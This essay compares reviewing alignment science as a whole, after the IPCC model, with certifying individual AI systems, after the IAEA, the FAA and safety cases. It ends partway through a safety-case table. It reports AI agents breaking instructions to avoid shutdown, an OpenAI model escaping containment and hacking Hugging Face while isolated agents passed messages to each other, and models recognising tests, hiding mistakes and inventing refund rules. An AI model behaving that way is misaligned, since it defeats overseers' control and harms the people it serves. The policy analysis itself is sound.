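# Assessing the State of Alignment Science versus Certifying a Particular AI System as Aligned

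## Two kinds of verdict and the bodies that give them

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is aligned if its aims and conduct fit what its developers and users intend and may rightly ask of it. A system with the wrong aims is not aligned, even if it behaves well because it has had no chance to do otherwise. A system that helps its user commit fraud is not aligned either, because the user has no right to ask for that help, although the system does what the user intends. "Alignment" also refers to the research field that studies how to make AI systems aligned.

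The claim that "alignment is solved" can mean that researchers know how to build AI systems that reliably do what they should, or that a particular system does so. Older fields have separate institutions for these two kinds of claim. Panels of scientists review what research has established about the climate, while inspectors visit individual nuclear plants and regulators examine individual aircraft.

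### Four readings of "solved"

The claim has at least four readings:

- Researchers know a reliable method for aligning AI systems.
- One given system is aligned.
- Every system that matters is aligned, meaning every system that could do serious harm if it were not.
- Competent outsiders have good grounds to believe one of the above.

A claim about a method needs to specify the range of AI capability it covers, because a method might work on present systems and fail on much more capable ones. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the most demanding range "safety at all scales", meaning that people could safely build even the most powerful AI agents possible. His own definition of solving the problem requires less. An actor must build superintelligent agents (AI that far outdoes human experts at nearly every cognitive task) and become able to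 draw out their main useful abilities safely. The actor must also avoid a "loss of control", in which AI systems seize power that nobody meant them to have and end up dominating the planet. The idea is that such an actor could then get the agents' help with the harder versions of the problem.

Under this definition, one careful actor can solve the problem and a loss of control can still follow, perhaps because a rogue system from elsewhere is already loose, or because the careful actor holds too small a share of the world's power. In that case, the second reading is true and the third is false. Carlsmith admits that it sounds strange to call a problem solved and then fail at it later, but he prefers a goal that people can reach to one that requires permanent security.

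The fourth reading is about evidence. A developer might know from confidential records that its system is aligned. Its claim would be true, but the public would have no good reason to believe it. A government deciding whether to permit the system is in roughly the same position, so a true claim is of little use to it without outside evidence.

A field verdict is a judgement on what a body of research has established, such as whether a reliable method of aligning AI systems exists. A system verdict is a judgement on one identified AI system, in a stated version and use. A developer verdict is a judgement on the organisation that builds and runs AI systems, including its procedures and its internal use of AI. Of the four readings, the claim about a method calls for a field verdict, and the claim about one system calls for a system verdict. Showing that every system that matters is aligned would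 take many system verdicts and some assurance that the list of systems is complete. A developer verdict settles none of the four by itself, but it affects how far anyone should trust what the developer reports about its own systems.

Field verdicts usually come from a literature-review body, a panel that assesses existing research and reports agreement, disagreement and gaps without inspecting anything itself. System verdicts more often come from an inspection agency, which examines particular objects, sites or organisations against a standard, using access the public lacks. Some inspection agencies issue certificates, which are formal statements that a named thing met a named standard when examined, under stated conditions. AI developers can also offer a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. People who call for an "IPCC for AI" or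 an "IAEA for AI" are referring to the best-known body of each kind.

### How the IPCC reviews a field

The World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. It has 195 member governments, and hundreds of scientists volunteer their time to write its reports. The fact sheet *What is the IPCC?* (IPCC, 2024) describes those reports as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. Authors may discuss what would follow from a given response to climate change, but they do not tell governments which response to choose.

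The panel does not conduct research, run models or take measurements itself, as the IPCC (2024) explains in *What literature does the IPCC assess?* Its Sixth Assessment Report drew on more than 66,000 existing sources. The panel's rules of procedure (IPCC, 2013) give priority to peer-reviewed work but also admit reports from governments, companies and research institutes. Authors may use unpublished material if they can justify it and reviewers can obtain a copy. Blogs, social media and personal communications do not qualify, and newspapers generally don't either, so Carlsmith's essay, which appeared on Substack, would probably be excluded.

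A typical report goes through these steps:

1. A scoping meeting drafts an outline, and the member governments decide whether to go ahead.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts. The elected bureau of the relevant working group picks the author teams, looking for a spread of scientific views and regions, and for a mix of newcomers and old hands. Teams may include people from industry and non-profits, as the IPCC (2024) notes in its fact sheet on author selection.
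3. The authors write a first draft, and any interested expert may comment on it, normally over eight weeks.
4. The authors revise the draft and add a short summary for policymakers. Experts and governments review both.
5. The authors prepare final versions. Governments comment in writing on the summary, then meet to approve it line by line.

Reviewers sent in 206,478 comments on the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, according to *How does the IPCC review process work?* (IPCC, 2024). Authors must answer every comment on the first and second drafts in writing, and the panel publishes the drafts, comments and answers alongside the final report. Each chapter has two to four review editors, who did not write it and who check that its authors have dealt with the comments and described genuine controversies fairly. The rules require authors to record scientifically valid views that they cannot reconcile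 with the consensus. A reader can therefore find out where the field disagrees as well as what most of it thinks.

Governments endorse IPCC texts in three ways, according to *How does the IPCC approve reports?* (IPCC, 2024). They "approve" the summaries for policymakers, which means they agree on every line. They go section by section to "adopt" the synthesis report, which draws the other reports together. They "accept" the long underlying reports, agreeing that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced without going through the wording. Scientists attend the approval session so that any change to the summary stays consistent with the chapters behind it. Governments therefore have a say in how the summary words the findings, which makes it harder for them to disown those findings later.

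The panel's vocabulary for uncertainty is the part of its process that a review of alignment research could borrow most easily. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks lead authors to first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. If both ratings are at the top, they then state a level of confidence, from "very low" to "very high", or a probability. If both are at the bottom, they report only the two ratings. On the separate probability scale, "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%.

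Confidence and probability are easy to mix up. We can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, even though heads is only "about as likely as not". Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid authors to use that phrase to mean that they don't know. They also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each author write down an estimate before the group discussion starts.

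Under this scheme, a panel on alignment, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI, would not need to answer yes or no. If it had to judge whether present training methods will keep working on systems far more capable than any that exist, the right entry might be "limited evidence, low agreement", with no confidence level, because nobody can have tested this directly and experts disagree about it. The panel could have high confidence in a narrower finding, such as that a certain kind of training reduces a certain fault in the models researchers have tried it on. However, Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that critics found authors applying the scheme inconsistently in the Fifth Assessment Report, and that the differences between its three scales remain unclear. A new panel that adopted the scheme would have to train its authors to use the terms consistently.

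Slowness is a bigger difficulty. To be cited in the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, a paper had to be accepted by a journal one to three months before the report's final draft was finished. After publication, the IPCC's error procedure covers mistakes that could have been avoided at the time, but it can't be used to add later findings, which have to wait for the next round. The current round began in July 2023, and the IPCC plans to release its synthesis report by late 2029. At that pace, a panel on AI would often be describing systems that developers had long since replaced.

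### How the IAEA inspects a state

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether particular states are keeping their promise under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. States other than the five recognised nuclear powers make this promise. They also accept "safeguards", which the IAEA describes as technical measures for independently verifying that a state is not diverting nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons.

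According to a tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the state first measures the nuclear material that its plants receive, produce, ship and lose. It then declares the totals and the facilities to the agency, which sends inspectors to verify the declaration. The state must also give the agency design information about each plant. For a new plant, it must do this before any nuclear material arrives, so that the agency can work out where material could leave unnoticed.

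The checking is based on bookkeeping. The material a plant held at the start of a period, plus what came in, minus what went out, should equal what it holds at the end. Any gap is called "material unaccounted for". Inspectors compare the operator's records with the state's reports, count items, take samples for laboratory analysis, and check seals and surveillance equipment. They assume that somebody may be trying to fool them. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* lists methods of concealment that include falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, and borrowing material from another plant for the length of the inspection.

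Until the 1990s the agency focused on material that states had declared. It then discovered undeclared material and activities in some states, and set out to verify that declarations were complete as well as correct. The Additional Protocol, a model agreement of 1997, gave it more legal powers to do this. The second and third readings of "solved" differ in the same way, because an examiner can be right about every AI system on a list and still miss one that its developer left off.

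The IAEA reports its safeguards conclusions to its governing board once a year. Before drawing a conclusion about a state, it must do enough checking, evaluate all the relevant information it holds, and follow up any anomalies, according to its *Drawing safeguards conclusions*. The strongest result is the "broader conclusion" that "all nuclear material in a State remains in peaceful activities". Only a state with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol can receive it. The agency bases this conclusion on having found no sign of diversion, undeclared production or undeclared material, so its reliability depends on how thoroughly the agency was able to look.

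In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. According to a statement to the agency's board by the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, 75 states have a broader conclusion and another 63 are still being evaluated.

### A measurable standard

Inspectors judge how much missing material matters using the agency's "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount at which they cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for material lost in processing, so they differ from critical masses, the amounts needed to sustain a chain reaction.

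The agency uses this unit to set its inspection goals. At a given plant, it aims to be able to conclude that nobody has removed one significant quantity or more over the accounting period, whether all at once or gradually. How soon it must detect a removal depends partly on how long it would take to turn the material into bomb components. This would take an estimated seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, so metal needs more frequent checks.

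One candidate for the counterpart in alignment is the computing power a developer uses to train a system. Examiners could measure it fairly well, but it is a measure of scale, and a large system may have good or bad aims.

Another candidate is a rate of misconduct. Carlsmith lists behaviours that would count as going rogue if neither the user nor the designer intended them, including resisting shut-down, misrepresenting safety-relevant facts, interfering with training and seeking unauthorised resources. An examiner could run a system through thousands of tests and count such cases. But the cases are not equal units, because one successful escape from a secure computer could matter more than a thousand small lies. A count of zero also covers only the situations the examiner thought to try.

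The agency's own practice suggests a third candidate. When its analysts work out how a state could acquire bomb material, they assess the state's means, not its intent, because a state without the material cannot build the weapon. The analogous threshold for AI would be the level of ability and access at which examiners could no longer rule out a disaster if the system were badly aligned. Below that level, they would not need to assess a system's aims. A system below it may still have the wrong aims but be too weak or too confined to do the damage. Regulators could use the threshold to decide which systems need a verdict on alignment, but they would still have no unit in which to express that verdict.

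### Design, aircraft and manufacturer

One regime can give several separate verdicts, as civil aviation in the United States shows. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues type certificates for designs, production certificates for manufacturers able to build to an approved design, and airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, according to a National Academies report on the agency's certification service. Manufacturers apply separately for design approval and manufacturing approval, and the FAA's *How it Works* lists the review of a manufacturer's quality system as its own task.

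The textbook *Airworthiness* defines a type certificate as the authority's statement that a design meets all the applicable requirements, and adds that permission to operate must come from an airworthiness certificate. The second certificate is needed because a factory can build a sound design badly. Under the U.S. Code, even a manufacturer with a production certificate may not present an aircraft that departs from the approved design.

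The verdict on the manufacturer saves a good deal of inspection. An archived FAA page, *Production Certificate*, states that the holder may obtain airworthiness certificates for its aircraft "without further showing". A manufacturer with only a type certificate may build for up to six months, according to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, and must make each product available for the agency's inspection during that time. So the FAA can check the builder thoroughly and the products lightly, or the reverse. The certificates are also not final, since the FAA issues an airworthiness directive to correct any unsafe condition it finds in aircraft it has already certified.

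The parallel with AI is loose in one respect. Inspectors check each aircraft for manufacturing faults, but developers can copy a finished model exactly, so such faults seldom appear in the copies. The copies may do very different work, though. One answers customers' questions and another can rewrite a bank's software, and conduct that is harmless in the first job may be ruinous in the second. A system verdict therefore has to name a use as well as a version. The parallel between the production certificate and the developer verdict is closer.

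No FAA certificate is a field verdict, because none is a judgement on the state of aeronautics. The field's knowledge enters earlier, through the requirements the agency uses to assess a design.

### Method and system

Either verdict, on the field or on a system, can be favorable while the other is unfavorable. The example in the table is a hypothetical AI assistant that handles refunds for a shop.

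| | This system is aligned | This system is not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| **Researchers know a reliable method** | The developer applies the whole method, and the assistant deals honestly with customers. | The developer is late for a launch and skips half the method. The assistant invents rules to avoid paying refunds. |
| **Researchers know no reliable method** | The assistant happens to turn out honest. The same team repeats the recipe on a larger model and gets a worse result. | The assistant has learned to please the people who grade it, and hides its mistakes from them. Nobody knows how to train this out. |

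The case at top right is the AI version of the badly built aircraft, and a favorable review of the science would not help the shop's customers. The case at bottom left has many precedents in engineering, though it may look less plausible. Medieval masons had no real theory of structures, yet many of their cathedrals still stand. Others fell down, as one would expect when builders could succeed without knowing exactly why.

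A known method makes a given system more likely to be aligned, and a long run of aligned systems would be some evidence that their developers had found a method. The table doesn't show what anyone can know about these things. The two assistants in the bottom row could look the same to a customer, and perhaps to an examiner who sees only the conversations.

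## The view that "solved" is a judgement on the science

On one view, only an assessment of alignment science as a whole can settle whether alignment is solved. Any judgement on a particular AI system depends on the research behind it, and people must make the riskiest decisions, such as whether to build a superintelligent system, before there is a system to judge.

### Why the science might come first

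An examiner needs tests, and somebody has to show that the tests work. Suppose an examiner gives an AI system a thousand chances to lie for its own advantage, and it never does. This is reassuring only if systems that lie in real use also tend to lie in the test. Researchers can check this by training some models to have a hidden fault, giving them to colleagues who don't know what the fault is, and counting how often the test exposes it. The result is a finding about the test, which belongs in the research literature, and the examiner needs it to know how far to trust the test.

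Research on such tests is at an early stage. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created to review the science, describes evaluation methods as "underdeveloped". It also reports that AI systems are getting better at recognising when someone is evaluating them and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. An inspector's tests may therefore become less reliable as systems become more capable, unless research on testing keeps up.

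Speed is another reason to judge methods rather than systems. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the evaluation group METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's August report that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier, and warns that automating this work could compress years of progress into months. A three-month inspection is practical if a system stays in use for two years, but not if the developer replaces it every six weeks.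 A finding about a method would cover every system developers build with it, as long as those systems stay within the range researchers have studied.

The number of systems also grows because people modify them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that the best of these models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones. No agency could examine every altered copy. However, a verdict on the field would help here only if the method still worked after retraining, and the Consensus notes that people can remove the safeguards on such models fairly easily.

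The best argument for this view is probably that a developer deciding whether to train a system far more capable than any before it has no such system to inspect yet. The developer can examine smaller models, or stop halfway through training and examine the unfinished system, but only research can show whether those results will carry over. Physicists faced a similar decision before the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Some had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and theorists on the Manhattan Project calculated that it would not. Inspecting the bomb could not have answered the question. But the theorists were working with well-tested physics, and alignment researchers have nothing as solid for predicting the aims of a system that nobody has trained yet.

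These arguments show that some decisions require a field verdict, but the case of the shop's badly trained refund assistant shows that a field verdict isn't always enough.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for a verdict on the field is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published in October 2025. The signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public strongly supports building it and researchers have reached a "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). A paragraph of context above the Statement, reprinted in the blogger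 thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, lists concerns ranging from human economic obsolescence to possible extinction.

The condition is about the science. It mentions no company, project or system, and a certificate for one developer's model would not meet it. But the word "will" makes it more demanding than a finding about methods. Scientists could agree that a careful developer can build superintelligence safely and still expect a careless one to build it first, in which case they would have no consensus that it "will be done safely". Taken literally, the condition requires a forecast of what developers will do as well as a judgement on what researchers know. Scientists could forecast safe development only if they trusted the developers, or trusted regulators to stop the bad ones.

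"Controllably" adds another requirement. An aligned system might still be impossible to stop or correct once it is running, and it would then fail the condition. The signatories don't specify who would decide that a consensus exists or how broad it would have to be.

### Exit conditions in proposed laws

Lawmakers have quoted the Statement without adopting its condition. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt the construction of new AI data centres. A summary of the bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes the Statement's words on scientific consensus. It also quotes an older open letter that asked AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months, a condition that depends only on time. According to the official title of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium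 Act* (2026), the moratorium would last until Congress enacts legislation that "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence". The moratorium could therefore end before researchers settle the science, or continue long after they have.

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It contains a ban and a pause. According to Sanders and Casar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the ban would be permanent. No discovery about alignment would lift it. A superintelligent system would be illegal even if every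 expert considered it aligned, and the people responsible could face up to 20 years in prison.

Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Sanders and Casar add that the department must have a process for reviewing models. These conditions all concern the regulator, and officials could meet them while researchers still had no reliable method of alignment. A board of AI experts would give the department scientific advice, but in the sponsors' summary the end of the pause does not depend on the board's conclusions.

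After the pause, the department would judge particular companies and systems. A company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Reviewing the plans would still depend on the state of the science, because officials can judge a system that doesn't exist yet only by what researchers know about the proposed method.

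The bill would also outlaw any system that shows any of six "superintelligence precursor" traits, which include the capacity to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to automate AI research. Reason objects that today's models, as the sponsors themselves describe them, would already be illegal. The traits mostly concern what a system can do, whatever its aims, so progress in alignment would not by itself make a system legal. Casar has since called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. In the interview that Reason cites, he spoke of holding it back "until we have better control on the situation", which could refer to research, regulation or both.

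Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, is closer to the Statement's position. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban but thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, until there are "much better ideas about regulation and alignment". The alignment part of that condition is a judgement on the state of the field.

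### Bodies that could give the verdict

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC. The General Assembly established the 40-member panel in 2025 through resolution 79/325. Its mandate resembles the IPCC's in that it documents where scientists agree and disagree but does not prescribe policy. The panel publishes annual reports, with thematic briefs on fast-moving issues in between, such as one in September 2026. The next annual report will inform a UN dialogue on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*.

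In that preliminary report, from July 2026, the UN panel in effect gives a negative verdict on the field. It finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems "are lacking", and that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". An agent is a system that can plan and act towards goals on its own. The panel also points to mounting evidence that agents already violate instructions. In laboratory settings, some have broken their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown.

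The sentence about guarantees is easy to overinterpret. No science guarantees that an aircraft won't crash, yet engineers have methods reliable enough for millions of people to fly. Obedience is also not quite the same as alignment. The finding on reliable methods is stronger evidence against any claim that alignment is solved, because that claim requires a reliable method.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, addresses similar questions. It reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI without recommending policies. Bengio chaired it, more than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. They judged that the systems of the time lacked the abilities needed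 for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, and they reported that experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control is. The judgement about abilities is now ten months old and may not hold for the newest models.

The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. Casper and Mindermann present it as a consensus on research priorities, so it mainly records what researchers think they should work on next. It still indicates the state of the science, because researchers would be unlikely to give top priority to a solved problem. One priority is to find alignment and control methods that work on systems that resist oversight. The contributors call such resistance "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". They also warn that developers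 increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which may leave human staff unable to verify the oversight.

The same document is more positive about some narrower problems. It states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that the science of protecting children from AI-generated abuse is fairly mature and the main obstacles are standards and adoption. A panel could therefore report that researchers have solved one part of AI safety and not another. More research will not help much where a good method exists but companies don't use it.

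### What a positive finding would contain

If one of these bodies ever concluded that alignment was solved, regulators would learn very little from a plain "yes". A usable finding would need at least five parts. The examples here are invented.

| Part | Example | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A published training procedure, including the checks at each stage | A developer skips a stage and still claims to have used the method. |
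| Range of systems | Agents that can work alone for up to a month and cannot alter their own training | Developers rely on the method for much more capable systems. |
| Failure rate | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 systems trained this way are misaligned | Readers take "reliable" to mean that the method never fails. |
| Confidence | Medium | Readers cannot tell a well-supported rate from a guess. |
| Dissent | A minority expects the method to fail on systems that recognise tests | Regulators don't know which weakness to look for. |

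The failure rate would be the hardest of these to establish. It measures how often the method produces a misaligned system, so a million tests on one system still give a sample of one. Suppose researchers have used the method on *n* systems, independently of each other, and none was misaligned. The true failure rate *p* could still be fairly high. A common upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring, found by solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. With 20 systems, the limit is about 14%. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 systems with no failures.

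Researchers could train 3,000 small models. But only a handful of organisations have trained frontier models, as the UN panel notes, so there would be the least evidence about the systems that matter most. The calculation also assumes that researchers would recognise a misaligned system.

A good theory could make up for some of the missing data. Engineers don't need to build thousands of copies of a new wing, because they understand why wings bear loads and can calculate how a new one will behave. A panel should therefore ask why the method works. The explanation would also help the panel decide where the range ends.

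### Late and hidden evidence

The UN panel describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to decide well but may get it too late to act on. AI panels are already much faster than the IPCC. The UN panel produces thematic briefs, and the International AI Safety Report published two interim updates in late 2025. But if years of progress happen in months, even a yearly report could miss several generations of systems.

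The effect of the delay depends on what developers may do in the meantime. Under the Statement's proposal, the prohibition would last until the panel reached a verdict, so a slow panel would postpone the benefits of superintelligence without exposing anyone to its dangers. But no such prohibition is in force, and Cappelletti reports that the Sanders and Casar bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Developers can keep working while the panel deliberates, which makes a late warning much less useful.

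An outdated positive finding would be worse, because developers might keep relying on a method that no longer worked. Stating the range in advance reduces this risk, because the finding would not apply to a system outside the range, even before the panel met again.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because companies have commercial reasons not to publish their training records, internal test results and failed experiments. A panel might therefore report that no reliable method exists when one company has one. That would arguably still be the right answer for policy, since other developers couldn't use the secret method and independent researchers couldn't check it.

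Unpublished failures are more dangerous, because if companies publish only the cases where a method worked, a panel reading the literature will overrate it. Company scientists can supply some of the missing results. Casper and Mindermann argue that rivals often share an interest in research on managing AI's risks, except where it involves sensitive intellectual property. That exception could be large, because a training technique that makes a system more trustworthy probably also makes it more valuable.

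### Mistaken consensus

Experts can agree and still be wrong. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge relied on a theory of suspension bridges that leading engineers accepted and that had worked well on heavier bridges. Their bridge had an unusually narrow and light deck, and in November 1940, four months after it opened, a moderate wind twisted the deck apart. The theory didn't account for how wind can set a flexible deck moving, which had mattered much less for stiffer bridges. Alignment researchers could make the same kind of mistake by accepting a method that works only on systems too weak to get around it.

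This is a good reason for a panel to state the range of its finding and record dissenting views. It is a weaker reason to prefer inspectors, since an inspector using the accepted theory would have passed the bridge.

Agreement among the existing bodies is also weaker evidence than it might seem. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus and signed the Statement. Staff of the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement, helped write and organise the Singapore Consensus. Such overlap is unsurprising in a small field, but it means the three reports are not independent checks.

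It is also unclear how broad a "broad" consensus must be. The UN panel uses the phrase for its own report, explaining that it does not expect any member to endorse every point. By that standard, a panel could declare alignment solved over the objections of the member who knew the most about it. If the standard were unanimity, one member could keep the prohibition in place whatever the evidence. It would be best to choose the threshold before anyone knows which side it will favour.

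### Whether researchers would recognise a solution

A consensus is worth having only if experts can tell a real solution from a false one, and experts disagree about whether they can. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the alignment problem, argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that the field could not recognise real progress. He also doubts that humans could check the work of an AI system capable enough to solve the problem.

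Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, disagrees. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he argues that checking is much easier than inventing in almost every area of research and development, and sees no reason for alignment research to be an exception. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejects the general principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022).

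Both sides can find examples. Confirming that a new chip is faster is easier than designing the chip. Confirming that a building is secure is much harder, because a burglar needs only one way in that the checker missed. Checking alignment is more like checking the building if a misaligned system might be looking for something the checker missed.

The main question is whether bad methods fail early. If they produce visible misconduct in weak systems, researchers can discard them and improve by trial and error, as engineers usually do. But a bad method might produce systems that behave well until they are powerful enough to get away with behaving badly. Good and bad methods would then yield the same results on every system anyone could safely study, and experts would have no observations to tell them apart.

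Researchers can test a proposed method by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether people who don't know what the fault is can use the method to remove it. If one method regularly succeeds and another doesn't, experts have a reason, independent of anyone's intuition, to prefer the first. However, the faults that people think of planting may be easier to remove than the ones that arise in ordinary training.

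The dispute has become more urgent as AI systems take on more of the research. A panel may soon have to review a literature produced largely by the same kind of system whose alignment is in question. If Christiano is right, human experts could check that work and reach a sound consensus on it. If Yudkowsky is right, they might endorse a method that only looks convincing. They might also fail to agree on a method that works, which would make the Statement's prohibition permanent in practice. Supporters of the Statement might accept that outcome, since they regard lifting the prohibition too early as the worse mistake. People who expect superintelligence to cure diseases and end poverty would see it as a great loss.

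## The view that each AI system must be certified

Others hold that "solved" is meaningful only when an examiner applies it to one AI system at a time. They want a verdict on each system before a developer relies on it for serious work, and they treat the state of the science as background.

One reason to certify each system is that particular systems do the harm. In July 2026 an internal research model at OpenAI got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet during a cybersecurity evaluation, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the model got out through a service OpenAI used to fetch software packages, and that agents supposed to be isolated from each other left messages for one another there. Somebody who examined the model's actual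 setup might have found these problems, but no review of the alignment literature would have.

Developers can also apply a sound method badly. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Even excellent research behind the filters would not have prevented this. The filters guard against misuse, not misalignment, but a developer could fail to apply an alignment method in the same way.

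Regulators in other industries also license products rather than sciences. Aviation regulators certify designs and aircraft, and drug regulators approve a particular drug for a particular condition. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it works. If regulators had waited for a complete theory of the brain, many patients would have gone without a useful drug. The comparison makes certifying AI look somewhat easier than it is, though, because an AI system, unlike a drug, may be able to tell that it is being tested.

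### How a safety case works

The usual proposal is that the developer write a safety case and someone else look for flaws in it. Safety cases come from older industries. After explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the public inquiry recommended that operators in British waters submit one for each installation. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, who knows the installation best.

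Several groups adapted the idea in 2024 to "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, list four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, then worked out a template for one kind of danger, in which the developer argues that a model is not good enough at hacking to pose an unacceptable risk. A case of that kind might go as follows (the details are invented):

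1. **Claim.** The model's hacking abilities do not pose an unacceptable risk.
2. **Scope.** The claim covers one version of the model, which the public can use through a chat window.
3. **Sub-claims.** The developer lists the ways the model could cause harm and makes a claim about each, such as that it would not help a novice break into a company's network.
4. **Evidence.** The model fails at practice break-ins that are easier than the real thing.
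5. **Known ways to fail.** The testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, or an attacker may find better prompts than they did.
6. **What would void it.** Somebody shows that the model can do the break-in after all, or the developer gives it new tools.

Goemans and colleagues point out that developers already rely on arguments like this when they report test results, but they leave most of the steps unstated. Writing the steps down lets an outsider see which one is missing.

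This example works by showing that the model can't do the harm. That argument is already becoming unavailable for hacking. By November 2026 OpenAI had put both versions of its GPT-6.2 model in the "Critical" tier for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Buhl and colleagues expect that for much more dangerous systems a developer would have to argue that its safeguards are effective, or that the system won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Only the last of these arguments is about alignment, and it is the hardest to make.

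Researchers have made some attempts to write alignment safety cases. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) builds one around debate, a technique in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, finds limitations in how alignment researchers have written such cases so far and draws on established safety engineering to rework one. The reworked case deals with deceptive alignment, where a system appears to share its developer's aims but doesn't.

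### A sketch for one system

Suppose a developer wants its staff to use an AI coding assistant, Heron 2.1, on the company's own software. The developer claims that *for the next six months, Heron 2.1 will not knowingly work against its developer while writing and testing code for staff.* "Knowingly" excludes honest mistakes, so an accidental bug doesn't violate the claim unless Heron recognises and hides it. The claim doesn't cover internet access or any work on Heron's own training or monitoring.

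The claim follows if all five of these sub-claims hold:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system in use is the one the examiners tested. | A comparison of the model weights, standing instructions and tools | Somebody edits the instructions after the tests. |
| 2. Heron did not knowingly work against the developer in the tests. | Transcripts of thousands of sessions, with planted chances to cheat | The graders miss subtle sabotage. |
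| 3. The tests cover the kinds of chances Heron will have in the job. | Replays of real coding sessions, and a list of what Heron can reach | Nobody thought of the temptation that matters. |
| **4. Heron behaves in the job as it does in the tests.** (least supported) | A comparison with monitored real work, a study of its reasoning, and a search for training tasks that rewarded looking good | Heron recognises tests and behaves well only there. |
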